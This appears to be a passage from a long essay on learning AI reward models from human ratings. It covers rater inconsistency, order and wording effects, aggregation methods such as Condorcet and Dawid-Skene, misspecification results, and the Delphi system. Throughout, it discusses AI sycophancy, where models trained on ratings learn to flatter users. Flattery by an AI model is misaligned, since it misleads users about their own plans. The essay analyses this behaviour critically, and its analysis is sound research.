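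Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave half the participants a chance to avoid these effects by asking them to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case, and by making them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the first trolley case as the others, but order and wording affected them just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or had held a stable opinion beforehand.

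Rawls's procedure would face a more serious problem if the order of cases also affected which principles people accept. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reported such an effect from an earlier experiment on the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to use a person's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. Among philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who had read Push first. When two pairs of cases were arranged to push responses in the same direction, the gap was 70% to 28%. But the later study did not reproduce the basic result, as 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. So the evidence that order changes which principles people accept is mixed, though there is strong evidence that it changes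 their verdicts on cases.

More recent work is slightly more favorable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five effects of wording and context. Overall, both groups' judgments shifted, and the philosophers' shifted somewhat less, but the difference was not significant. In one case a man could divert a shark from five swimmers toward a fisherman, and the question mentioned either the swimmers' survival or the fisherman's death. Only the laypeople answered differently depending on the wording. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that this result would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of cases they tested. They also say that nobody can predict without empirical testing where philosophers will have the advantage.

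Verdicts that are sometimes swayed by order or wording still carry information. Suppose that order or wording settles 30% of the verdicts of the rater who approves 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and that in those cases she approves half the answers, right or wrong. Overall she then approves 64% of right answers and 43% of wrong ones. If an answer was as likely to be right as wrong, her approval raises the probability that it is right to 60% instead of 64%. A developer can also show the two outputs in random order, so that order at least doesn't favour one answer across the whole pool. Trolley problems are also hard by design, and philosophers who waver over them might be steady about whether to tell a buyer that a ladder is rotten. Still, the experiments give a developer no reason to assume that a doctorate in ethics makes someone immune to these influences.

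### Whether raters agree with themselves

The same idea applies to the people who produce training data. Ghafouri and colleagues, who question whether raters have stable preferences at all, divide responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and responds because the task demands it. A constructed preference is a view the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it changes with the context. A measurement artefact comes from a badly designed task or a rater who misread it. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, though it may not be fully settled.

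A single click is not enough to distinguish these, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking again in four ways. The developer can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the two outputs, or ask about a different item that raises the same value. For yes-or-no answers, the simplest score is the share of repeated items on which the rater gave the same answer. Tossing a coin would give a score near one half. On a scale from 0 to 100, two ratings count as the same if they are close, for example within 15 points.

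Most training data cannot be used to check whether a rater is consistent, because nobody asks the same rater about the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used two collections in which the same person rated similar items: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. A rater's scores for two near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 pairs (36%) in PluriHarms.

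The authors also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of his or her rated pairs. This figure and the 20% can both be true only if a minority of raters supplied a large share of the consistent pairs. The 20% is closer to what a reward model learns from, because it describes the typical pair rather than the typical rater.

They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which a rater had scored exactly the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by kind.

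| Kind of response | Cases out of 44 | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
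| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political claim about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, and allow for differences in values |

These proportions do not describe ratings in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. They also sorted the cases using their own judgment about which prompts give a person something to have a preference about. Reassuringly, the non-attitudes include many greetings and thank-yous, which matter little morally. The inconsistencies on value-laden prompts were mostly constructed preferences, which carry some information. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, a rater who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a developer can reasonably train on it.

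The PluriHarms results are more troubling, since they concern harm. On pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to the same request in other technical language. On pairs where one prompt was clearly worse, 7.9% of ratings scored the worse prompt more than 15 points lower. One rater gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version in which the torment lasted for days.

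The paper reports that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so inattention does not explain all of them. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits did not predict which raters would be inconsistent. A developer who wants consistent raters therefore has to test them, and cannot rely on recruiting by these traits or by academic degree.

### Which raters the developer keeps

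In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful, out of 100, than the less consistent half, so the effect of inconsistency did not average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Their abstract also describes the 13.2 points as the shift caused by removing these raters, but the results section gives it as the gap between the halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the pool's average by about half that gap.

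So the choice of which raters to keep changes nearly one harm verdict in five, but it is less clear that the changes are improvements. The consistent raters may be stricter because they have thought about harm and hold a settled view. But a rater who scores every prompt at 100 is also perfectly consistent and as strict as possible, and her verdicts have a likelihood ratio of 1. More generally, scores near the top of the scale have less room to differ, so the scale itself could produce some of the link between strictness and consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

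A rater can be consistent without being very accurate about morality, or the reverse. Someone who has always believed that flattery is kind will reward it today, next month and in any wording, and a whole pool of raters who share that belief can pass every test in the list. A rater torn between kindness and candour may contradict herself but still favour the right answer more often than not. Repeating questions is worthwhile because it identifies answers that carry no information at all. For the remaining raters, the developer still needs clear cases, known facts and reasons to show that their verdicts carry moral information.

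### What a rating is evidence of

A likelihood ratio concerns a particular claim, so the same click can be strong evidence for one claim and no evidence for another. Suppose raters choose the praising answer 80% of the time when it is the more pleasant one to read and 30% of the time when it isn't. Their clicks are then good evidence about which answer is more pleasant. But if they choose praise equally often whether or not the user has earned it, their clicks give no evidence about whether it was earned.

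The question a developer asks raters affects which claim their answers bear on. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people answer differently when asked whether something has a certain feature than when asked whether it breaks a rule. They concluded that developers who train models to judge people need to change how they collect labels.

The difference makes sense, because applying a rule takes more than noticing a feature. A rater may agree that a reply doesn't mention that costs exceed sales, and still deny that it breaks a rule against misleading users, because the user had already stated that fact in the prompt. If the developer trained the system on answers to the factual question as though they were verdicts on the rule, the system would learn a stricter rule than the raters accept.

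The developer should still ask the factual question, because it can check only those answers against the user's accounts to see which raters read carefully. Putting each question to different raters would also reveal where people make exceptions. But neither question tests whether the rule is a good one. To learn that, the developer has to describe the situation without the rule and ask which reply treats the user better.

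Even then, raters may not understand the question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater may answer consistently, so repeating the questions will not expose the difference. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response, and some of those who preferred the agreeable one may have been accurately reporting which was more supportive. If so, their choices were good evidence of supportiveness, which was not what the developer meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or comparing how different groups respond to the same items. Rewriting the instructions can resolve a disagreement about the word, but not one about values.

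## Inferring a reward from verdicts that contain errors

The conclusion a developer draws from raters' verdicts depends on the developer's rater model, which is an assumption about how verdicts arise from what is right together with the rater's errors. In the test with clear cases, the pool split 60–40 for encouragement whenever a plan was hopeless, so a developer who knew this would treat the same split on a new plan as evidence against praise. Without that knowledge, a developer would take the split as evidence for praise.

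Anyone who fits a reward model relies on a model of the raters, even if it is unstated. Under the usual one, the Bradley-Terry formula, raters tend to choose the better output, make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality, and are not systematically swayed by anything except quality. Researchers call this noisy rationality. According to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), methods for learning rewards from people still typically assume either noisy rationality or perfect choices, although people's input is routinely worse than either assumption implies.

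### One split, two explanations

Suppose that flattery can add to an answer's appeal without making the answer any better. The gap that the raters' choices reveal is then a sum:

observed gap = difference in real value + bias

Sixty votes out of a hundred for the flattering answer give an observed gap of 0.405 in its favour. That answer may really be better by 0.405, with no bias, or it may be worse by 0.5, with a bias of +0.905. Either way, the formula gives a 60% chance that a rater picks it, so both explanations make the votes equally probable, however many are collected. If the developer starts out thinking the second explanation is three times as likely as the first, the votes cannot change those odds.

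Changing what the raters see can distinguish the two explanations. The developer could delete the compliments from the flattering answer, keep its advice, and ask a new group of a hundred raters to compare the edited answer with the candid one. If the first group liked the advice, about 60% of the new group should still choose the edited answer. If the first group was responding to the compliments, deleting them removes the bias, the gap becomes −0.5, and 62% should choose the candid answer. The two predictions for the edited answer, 60% and 38%, are 22 percentage points apart, and the standard error on a hundred votes is about five points, so one round of voting would normally be enough to tell which is right.

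Suppose 62% do choose the candid answer. The developer has learned that the compliments added 0.905 to the reward inferred from the raters' choices, but not that this effect is a bias. If the user needed encouragement to keep going, deleting the compliments made the answer worse, and the raters may have been right both times. Whether the effect is a bias depends on what a loan would do to this user, and the votes contain no information about that.

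Once the developer has made that judgment, correcting the scores is easy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a system more sycophantic. They assume that a rise in agreement is unwanted.

Some biases, such as the effect of an option's position on the screen, need no such argument because everyone already accepts that they are errors. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 people recruited online to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Each person saw all 28 pairings of eight patient profiles, which combined age, drinking and other illness. Half saw each pair in one order and half saw it reversed. Suppose the top position adds 0.3 to a patient's appeal and the real gap between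 the two patients is 0.5. The two halves then choose the better candidate 69% and 55% of the time, which averages to 62%, the same as with no position effect. The researchers didn't need to know how large the effect was or whether there was one.

They could do this because a patient's place on a screen has nothing to do with who should get a kidney. Age is more contentious. The young patient who rarely drank and had no other major illness won 94.0% of comparisons, and part of that preference might be a considered view or a prejudice against the old. Freedman and colleagues had therefore first asked 100 other people which attributes a policy morally ought to take into account. Eighty responses listed age as something that ought to count, and ten listed it as something that ought not to. But the question had given age as an example, which the researchers admit probably led more people to mention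 it. They were right to look outside the comparisons for a judgment about which attributes matter, but that judgment came from other people, who also make errors.

### Intervening on a biased learner

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for users who learn from the outcomes of their own choices. For example, a shop owner keeps choosing among several kinds of advertising, each of which either brings in customers in a given week or doesn't. One kind works half the time, but the owner mistakes one failure in five for a success, so it seems to work 60% of the time. A second owner makes no mistakes and lives in a town where it really works 60% of the time. If the other kinds of advertising match in the same way, and the two owners start with the same beliefs and use the same rule for choosing, their choices follow the same probabilities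 however long anyone watches. An AI system that sees only the choices can only guess which owner is biased.

Biechy and colleagues also show when intervening would help. Suppose the owner has confirmation bias, so the more they believe in the advertisement, the more likely they are to overlook its failures. The system could make the advertisement fail many times in a row. An accurate learner would give up on it, but a biased learner who began with enough confidence would probably carry on, and the paper gives a formula for how many failures are enough to tell them apart. The same test can be useless against a fixed bias, because an owner who notices every failure but overlooks some successes would react to a run of failures just as an accurate owner would. So an intervention has to target the particular error suspected. Making a shop's advertising fail would harm the owner, but removing the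 compliments from a chatbot's answer serves the same purpose without harming anyone.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this preference for simplicity doesn't work for inferring what people want from what they do.

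They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns what the person wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward at all fits any behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Three absurd explanations therefore fit everything a person ever does:

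- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
- The person is perfectly irrational, wants the opposite, and always picks the worst option.

Observing the person in more situations does not rule out any of these. A system that tried to serve the person without assuming anything about the planner could not guard against serious mistakes. Whatever it did, some possible reward would leave it with at least half of the largest loss that any course of action could produce.

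Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The three absurd explanations are among the simplest, because a program that reproduces the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of them. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives another explanation of nearly the same length.

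The mirror image is easy to see in the Bradley-Terry formula if it includes a number β for how closely a rater's choices follow the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

The formula gives 60% both when β = 1 and the gap is 0.405 and when β = −1 and the gap is −0.405. Raters tend to choose the better answer in the first case and the worse one in the second. Fitting the formula to verdicts cannot distinguish the two cases, so anyone who sets β to a positive number is assuming that raters are right more often than wrong.

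Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that sensible explanations are more complicated than absurd ones, and they present this as a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to specify each bias and its strength. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include, for example, that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so an observer who settles on one account adds information that the behaviour did not contain.

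The result does not rule out learning what people want, since everyone judges what others want and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Developers therefore don't seriously worry that raters want bad answers and keep choosing good ones by accident. But these assumptions are much less help in deciding whether raters like praise because it helps people or because it is pleasant to read, since both explanations are sensible.

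*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, explains why the problem is worse for preferences than for physics. If two theories of gravity make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, but it doesn't matter which one an engineer uses. With preferences it does matter, because a chatbot that serves the wish for praise and one that serves the interest in a sound business will give different answers to the user with the business plan, even if both wishes explain the user's behaviour equally well.

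More detailed evidence about the rater can help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and think his hand is better because he seems confident. She calls in both cases, but an observer who had a record of her reasoning and understood it could tell which was true. Raters' written reasons could similarly show whether they chose praise to help the user or because they enjoyed reading it.

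### How wrong a rater model can be

Skalse and Abate stress in a series of papers on inferring rewards from behaviour that no rater model will ever be exactly right. They ask which errors in the model still leave the inferred reward usable. Their results cover people who act over time. The simplest case is a single choice between two outputs, where noisy rationality reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

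Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that noisy rationality tolerates quite a lot of error in its assumptions about how people choose if the only aim is to identify the best option. People don't have to follow the formula, as long as they sometimes choose every option and choose the best one most often. A model on which people always choose the best option tolerates no errors. The result is encouraging for a developer whose raters are merely careless, but it doesn't help if 60% of raters choose the flattering answer when it is worse, because then they don't choose the best option most often.

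Getting the whole ranking right, including how much a gain on one question makes up for a loss on another, is much harder. Skalse and Abate show that noisy rationality then tolerates only a wrong value of β, and that β has to be the same throughout. Suppose raters are careful about style and hurried about harm. On style, a real gap of 1 is inferred as 1. On harm, a real gap of 2 is inferred as 0.5, because hurried raters choose almost at random. The majority of raters is right on both questions, but a system that gets style right and harm wrong scores 0.5 higher than a system that does the reverse, when it is actually worse by 1. Careless ratings of harm therefore make harm count for less in the inferred reward.

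A later paper by the same researchers, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. An arbitrarily small mistake about how much people discount the future can produce a reward almost unrelated to the true one. Raters who compare two finished answers are not planning over time in this sense, so that result matters more for systems that learn from watching people at work. Another result applies directly to ratings. For any model in which choices vary smoothly with the reward, limiting the errors in the observed behaviour, however strictly, does not guarantee a limit on the error in the reward.

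With two outputs, a reward gap of +0.04 gives a 51–49 split and a gap of −0.04 gives 49–51, so a tiny shift in the votes reverses the conclusion. Lopsided splits are harder to reverse. If an unbiased pool would choose the candid answer 95% of the time, a bias of 0.905 toward the flattering one reduces that to about 88%, and the majority is still right. A developer therefore doesn't need to know the exact size of the bias if they can defend an upper limit on it. If compliments never shift the gap by more than 1, any split wider than 73–27 identifies the better answer, but the 60–40 split is too narrow to do so.

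These theorems concern what can be guaranteed in the worst case, so typical errors may be much smaller. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them. Improving a rater model is therefore worthwhile even if it remains imperfect.

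A developer can also assume less and accept a weaker conclusion. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what to do. An observer who assumes only that their average loss from choosing badly shrinks toward zero can in general learn only which action they prefer in each situation. Learning how much they prefer it, or how they rank the other actions, requires a stronger assumption such as noisy rationality. Similarly, a developer who trusts raters only to choose the better answer more often than not may learn which answer is better but has no reason to believe that the gap is 0.405. Training on a reward model uses the size of the gaps, so it relies on the stronger assumption.

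### Adding more raters

Developers commonly try to reduce errors by pooling the verdicts of many people. The classic justification is a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and each voter independently has the same chance, greater than one half, of being right. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

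If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, the majority of three raters is right 78% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. With eleven raters, the majority is right 92% of the time.

The theorem also implies that if each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because most people prefer flattery, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. The case for relying on majority ratings therefore depends heavily on the assumption that raters are better than chance on this kind of question.

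Independence between raters matters just as much. In a second hypothetical pool, one item in five misleads every rater, for example because the worse answer is beautifully written. On the other items, each rater is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But however many raters the developer adds, all of them will be wrong on that fifth of the items.

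| Number of raters | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if one item in five fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 79.9% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

Testing raters individually would not reveal any difference between these pools, and measuring their agreement would make the worse pool look better. Two raters agree on 58% of items in the first pool and 82.5% in the second. A developer who saw 82.5% agreement and assumed independent errors would conclude that each rater was right about 90% of the time.

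Unanimous verdicts are the least trustworthy in the second pool. A fifth of the items fool all eleven raters, who also agree unanimously on about 23% of the rest, so slightly more than half of the unanimous verdicts are wrong. When the raters disagree, the majority is almost always right. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers often filter out items on which raters disagree, or give them less weight. In this pool, a developer who kept only the unanimous items would be training on verdicts that are wrong more than half the time.

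The example is extreme, because nobody expects every rater to fall for the same trick every time. But raters can make the same mistake without talking to each other or working for the same company, because the item can mislead each of them separately. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a persistent shift caused by working conditions survives averaging even if each rater's state is independent of the others'. Correlation between raters is a separate problem. It reduces the number of effectively independent verdicts, so a thousand ratings might carry only as much information as a hundred independent ones. The paper proposes tests for such effects but does not yet report any measurements.

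Whether a majority vote is appropriate depends on what the ratings are evidence of. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that reducing the votes to a single answer can be defended by reasoning like Condorcet's when raters are trying to detect an objective fact, such as whether an answer is harmful. If the ratings are evidence of what the community thinks, the developer should keep the percentages, because the goal is to estimate how opinion is divided. Reducing a 60–40 split to the majority answer would discard most of that information.

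### Weighting the raters

Some raters are better than others, and a simple majority ignores this. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how accurate each person is when nobody knows the right answers. They had in mind clinicians who examine the same patients and record different findings. An analyst using the method on ratings would proceed as follows:

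1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, judged by the provisional answers.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, so that more accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

If one rater turns out to be right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the first rater's verdict can outweigh the other two. Her verdict multiplies the odds of her answer by 9, while theirs together multiply the odds of the other answer by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, hers is right with probability 80%. The method also identifies careless raters, and it can use the verdicts of someone who has misread the instructions and consistently clicks the wrong button.

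All of this assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the right answer to the item is fixed. Suppose a weakness for compliments makes eight of eleven raters choose the wrong answer on the same fifth of the items, and nobody makes any other mistakes. The majority verdict always matches the eight, so the analyst first estimates that the eight are right 100% of the time and the other three only 80%, when the reverse is true. Recalculating the answers with these estimates gives the three even less influence, and repeating the steps changes nothing.

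Nothing in the data would correct this. Calling the eight wrong on a disputed item means assuming eight errors, while calling the three wrong means assuming only three. The method favours the second explanation because it makes the verdicts more probable if errors are independent. The method also has the mirror-image problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If "right" and "wrong" are swapped throughout, so that a rater who was 90% accurate becomes 10% accurate, the fit is equally good. Starting from the majority verdict assumes that this swap has not happened.

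Both methods therefore treat a shared error as the truth. Condorcet's reasoning makes the developer more confident in the error as more people repeat it, and Dawid and Skene's method also gives less weight to anyone who disagrees.

### Which predilections cancel out

Rawls also expected individual predilections to cancel out over many judges and many kinds of case. He is right about predilections that really are individual. A rater who loves restaurants will be too generous to a plan for a bistro, and another who lost money in one will be too harsh. As more such raters are added, their average rating moves toward what the plan deserves, just as eleven independent 70% raters do better together than one does alone.

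A liking for compliments is different because it pushes nearly everyone who has it in the same direction on nearly every plan, so adding more people or more plans will not cancel it. Rawls's rule that judges must have nothing to gain removes some shared errors, but not this one, because the pleasure of reading praise is not a stake in the outcome, and a calm, honest and well-informed person can feel it.

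Rawls's procedure is still stronger than a vote because it lets principles correct verdicts. A vote on the business plan uses only the raters' verdicts on that plan, but someone following Rawls can also ask whether the raters would excuse a surveyor who praised a house with a cracked foundation.

### What the developer has to defend separately

A developer who infers a reward from ratings therefore needs reasons of another kind for at least four assumptions:

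- The raters are right more often than wrong on this kind of question.
- Particular influences on their choices, such as compliments or screen position, are errors, and others, such as sympathy for the user, are not.
- Any remaining bias is too small to reverse the result, and raters are about equally careful on questions whose scores the developer compares.
- The raters do not share too many of their mistakes.

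The first is the easiest to support with clear cases. The second is a moral judgment, and the developer should state it openly instead of leaving it implicit in the choice of formula. Experiments like the one with the deleted compliments can estimate the size of a bias only if somebody has already thought of it.

Developers could also easily use clear cases to test the fourth assumption. Suppose individual raters get 70% of a hundred clear items right. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of eleven raters should get about 92 right. If the majority gets only 80, the raters are making the same mistakes, and the developer should stop treating each extra vote as independent evidence. The 12-point gap is large enough to notice, because the standard error on a hundred items is less than three points when the true figure is 92%.

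This test misses any error that the people who wrote the answer key also make. Hiring practices can make this worse. According to Coyne, when OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time on a screening task. The researchers said openly that they were training the models on their own preferences, so this was a reasonable way to find people who would apply those preferences. But a pool chosen this way is more likely to share the researchers' mistakes, and citing its agreement with the researchers would be the circular argument that Rawls warned against.

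Coyne suggests a better way to select raters who are supposed to detect harm. Often only people in a particular situation can see how a decision will hurt them, so the developer should look for raters from a wide range of situations, even if the pool does not mirror the population. Someone who has had to close a business might notice at once a problem in the flattering answer that the eleven other raters missed. She would still have only one vote in twelve, and Dawid and Skene's method would rate her as less reliable because she dissented. The developer therefore has to find out why she disagrees before averaging her verdict with the rest.

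## Checking what was learned against stated principles

Suppose the rater who once closed a business explains that she voted against the flattering answer because she thinks it encourages the user to borrow money against sales that will never come. Other people can turn her reason into a rule, test it on cases involving a doctor or a surveyor, and argue about whether to keep it. A reward model also scores the flattering answer, but its score comes without a reason that people could test on other cases.

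Some of Rawls's four tests for explications cannot be applied to a reward model, because it does not consist of a few principles that people can discuss, as his explications do.

### Which of Rawls's tests a reward model can take

Developers routinely test whether a reward model matches the raters' verdicts. They hold back some comparisons during fitting and count how often the model gives a higher score to the answer the raters chose. Rawls sets a stricter standard in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, where a single wrong case can show that an explication is unsatisfactory. But he applies it only to verdicts on which competent judges agree. Reward models train on split votes, and if raters split 60–40 on every pair, no rule could match more than 60% of the individual votes.

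A developer can apply part of the test of settling disputed cases to a reward model. The model returns a score for any pair, so the developer can show judges the answer it scores higher and ask whether nearly all of them accept the result after discussion. But the model adds no arguments to that discussion. If it scores candour higher on the business plan, the 40 raters who chose candour already agreed, and the other 60 have been given no new reason to change their minds.

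A reward model cannot be tested by whether it wins free agreement after open criticism. People can come to trust it because of its record, as they trust a thermometer. But that record consists of matching earlier verdicts, so relying on it repeats the matching test.

A model's score also cannot be tested against a contrary verdict, a test that the rule against blaming people for unchosen traits passed. A rater who learns that a model scored her preferred answer 0.4 lower has learned only that most raters would probably disagree with her. She might look again because of the score, but it gives her no reason to change her mind.

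Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. They found that the evaluations mainly test whether a model agrees with human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, the most explicit attempt to build a system on Rawls's 1951 paper. Delphi is a language model that reads a short description of a situation and returns a moral judgment, for example that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is bad. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines 1.7 million crowdworker judgments from earlier datasets. The public sent more than four million queries to the online demonstration.

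The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8% of unseen examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had no such training. The figure comes from 1,000 examples, each checked by three crowdworkers, with the majority deciding. Delphi also responds sensibly to added detail. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On 259 situations written to test this, every change in Delphi's judgment went in the same direction as the change in people's judgments.

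This is a strong result on matching, but much of the agreement may come from easy cases. In a related measurement, Delphi reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the examples, compared with 93.2% after training on all of them. If fewer than 2,000 judgments are enough to predict most of the others, those others are probably ones people rarely disagree about. Matching them gives little information about questions like the one that split the hundred raters.

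Delphi also lacks most of what Rawls required before the matching starts. According to Jiang and colleagues, Rawls envisioned presenting a variety of scenarios to various people and finding the patterns in their judgments. This leaves out his requirements that the judges be competent and that their judgments meet certain conditions, such as a careful look at the facts. Delphi's crowdworkers judged snippets such as "stealing money if you are bored", and many of the situations came from the discussion site Reddit. This makes Delphi much closer to a psychological or sociological study, which Rawls sharply distinguished from an explication because an explication is restricted to considered judgments and is not concerned with causes.

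It also has no stated principles to check, because its underlying model consists of 11 billion parameters rather than a short list like Rawls's seven principles. Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose examples over rules because abstract rules conflict in real situations. For instance, a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings. Learning from examples also reduces the need for researchers to use their own moral judgment. These are good reasons to build a predictor this way, but the resulting predictor can't be put to any test that depends on people understanding and discussing a principle.

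### Whether Delphi describes or prescribes

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi "descriptive", meaning that it predicts what people judge and makes no claim about moral truth. Critics attacked this label within weeks, in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Talat, Blix and colleagues gave a fuller version of the critique in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), arguing that a system that generates moral judgments cannot avoid prescribing. Calling an act wrong means saying how people ought to behave. Delphi answers "It's rude" instead of reporting, as a survey can, that most respondents call something rude.

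Talat and colleagues also object to averaging, and they call deriving norms from existing judgments "populism without democracy". The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight can come very close, and anyone can check it on a scale. Moral answers can't be checked that way, and the average opinion is often just the current one. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn the prejudice. Societies gave up slavery because people argued against accepted opinion, and a system that hands down verdicts leaves no room for argument.

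In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues keep the label but make narrower claims under it. In 2021 they wrote that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. In 2025 they wrote that its predictions "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers" at the same rate, and the abstract describes a system that predicts the judgments of US participants. They release the data without necessarily endorsing the judgments in it, acknowledge that the annotators were mostly educated, white Americans, and say that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to ethical decisions. They also note that critics have questioned the competence of the judges in such studies, and reply that the studies reliably describe patterns of moral judgment. That may be true, but it does not show that the judgments are good.

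I agree with Talat and colleagues about the label and with Jiang and colleagues about the value of the experiment. The word "descriptive" would fit if Delphi had printed "American crowdworkers would probably call this rude". But the 2025 paper also describes using Delphi's output as a standard, to pick the most socially positive sentences while another model writes a story and to steer a game-playing agent away from harmful actions. Like training on a reward model, these uses need a reason to think the judgments are right, and calling the judgments descriptive doesn't provide one. Talat and colleagues show that crowd judgments cannot settle moral questions, but they don't show that those judgments are worthless as evidence. Much of what they ask for, such as debate and the right to contest a verdict, resembles Rawls's demand for open criticism.

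### Adding rules to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues describe their bottom-up method as the one Rawls proposed in 1951, and write that he later amended it so that principles could correct shared prejudice. But the 1951 paper already allows a principle to override a verdict, so a version of Delphi based only on that paper would still need a way to correct verdicts.

The researchers tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social and demographic identities, which produced about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or social class. When the researchers inserted the word "should", the overall rate fell to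 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned that poor people should have rights that, in many places, they lack in practice.

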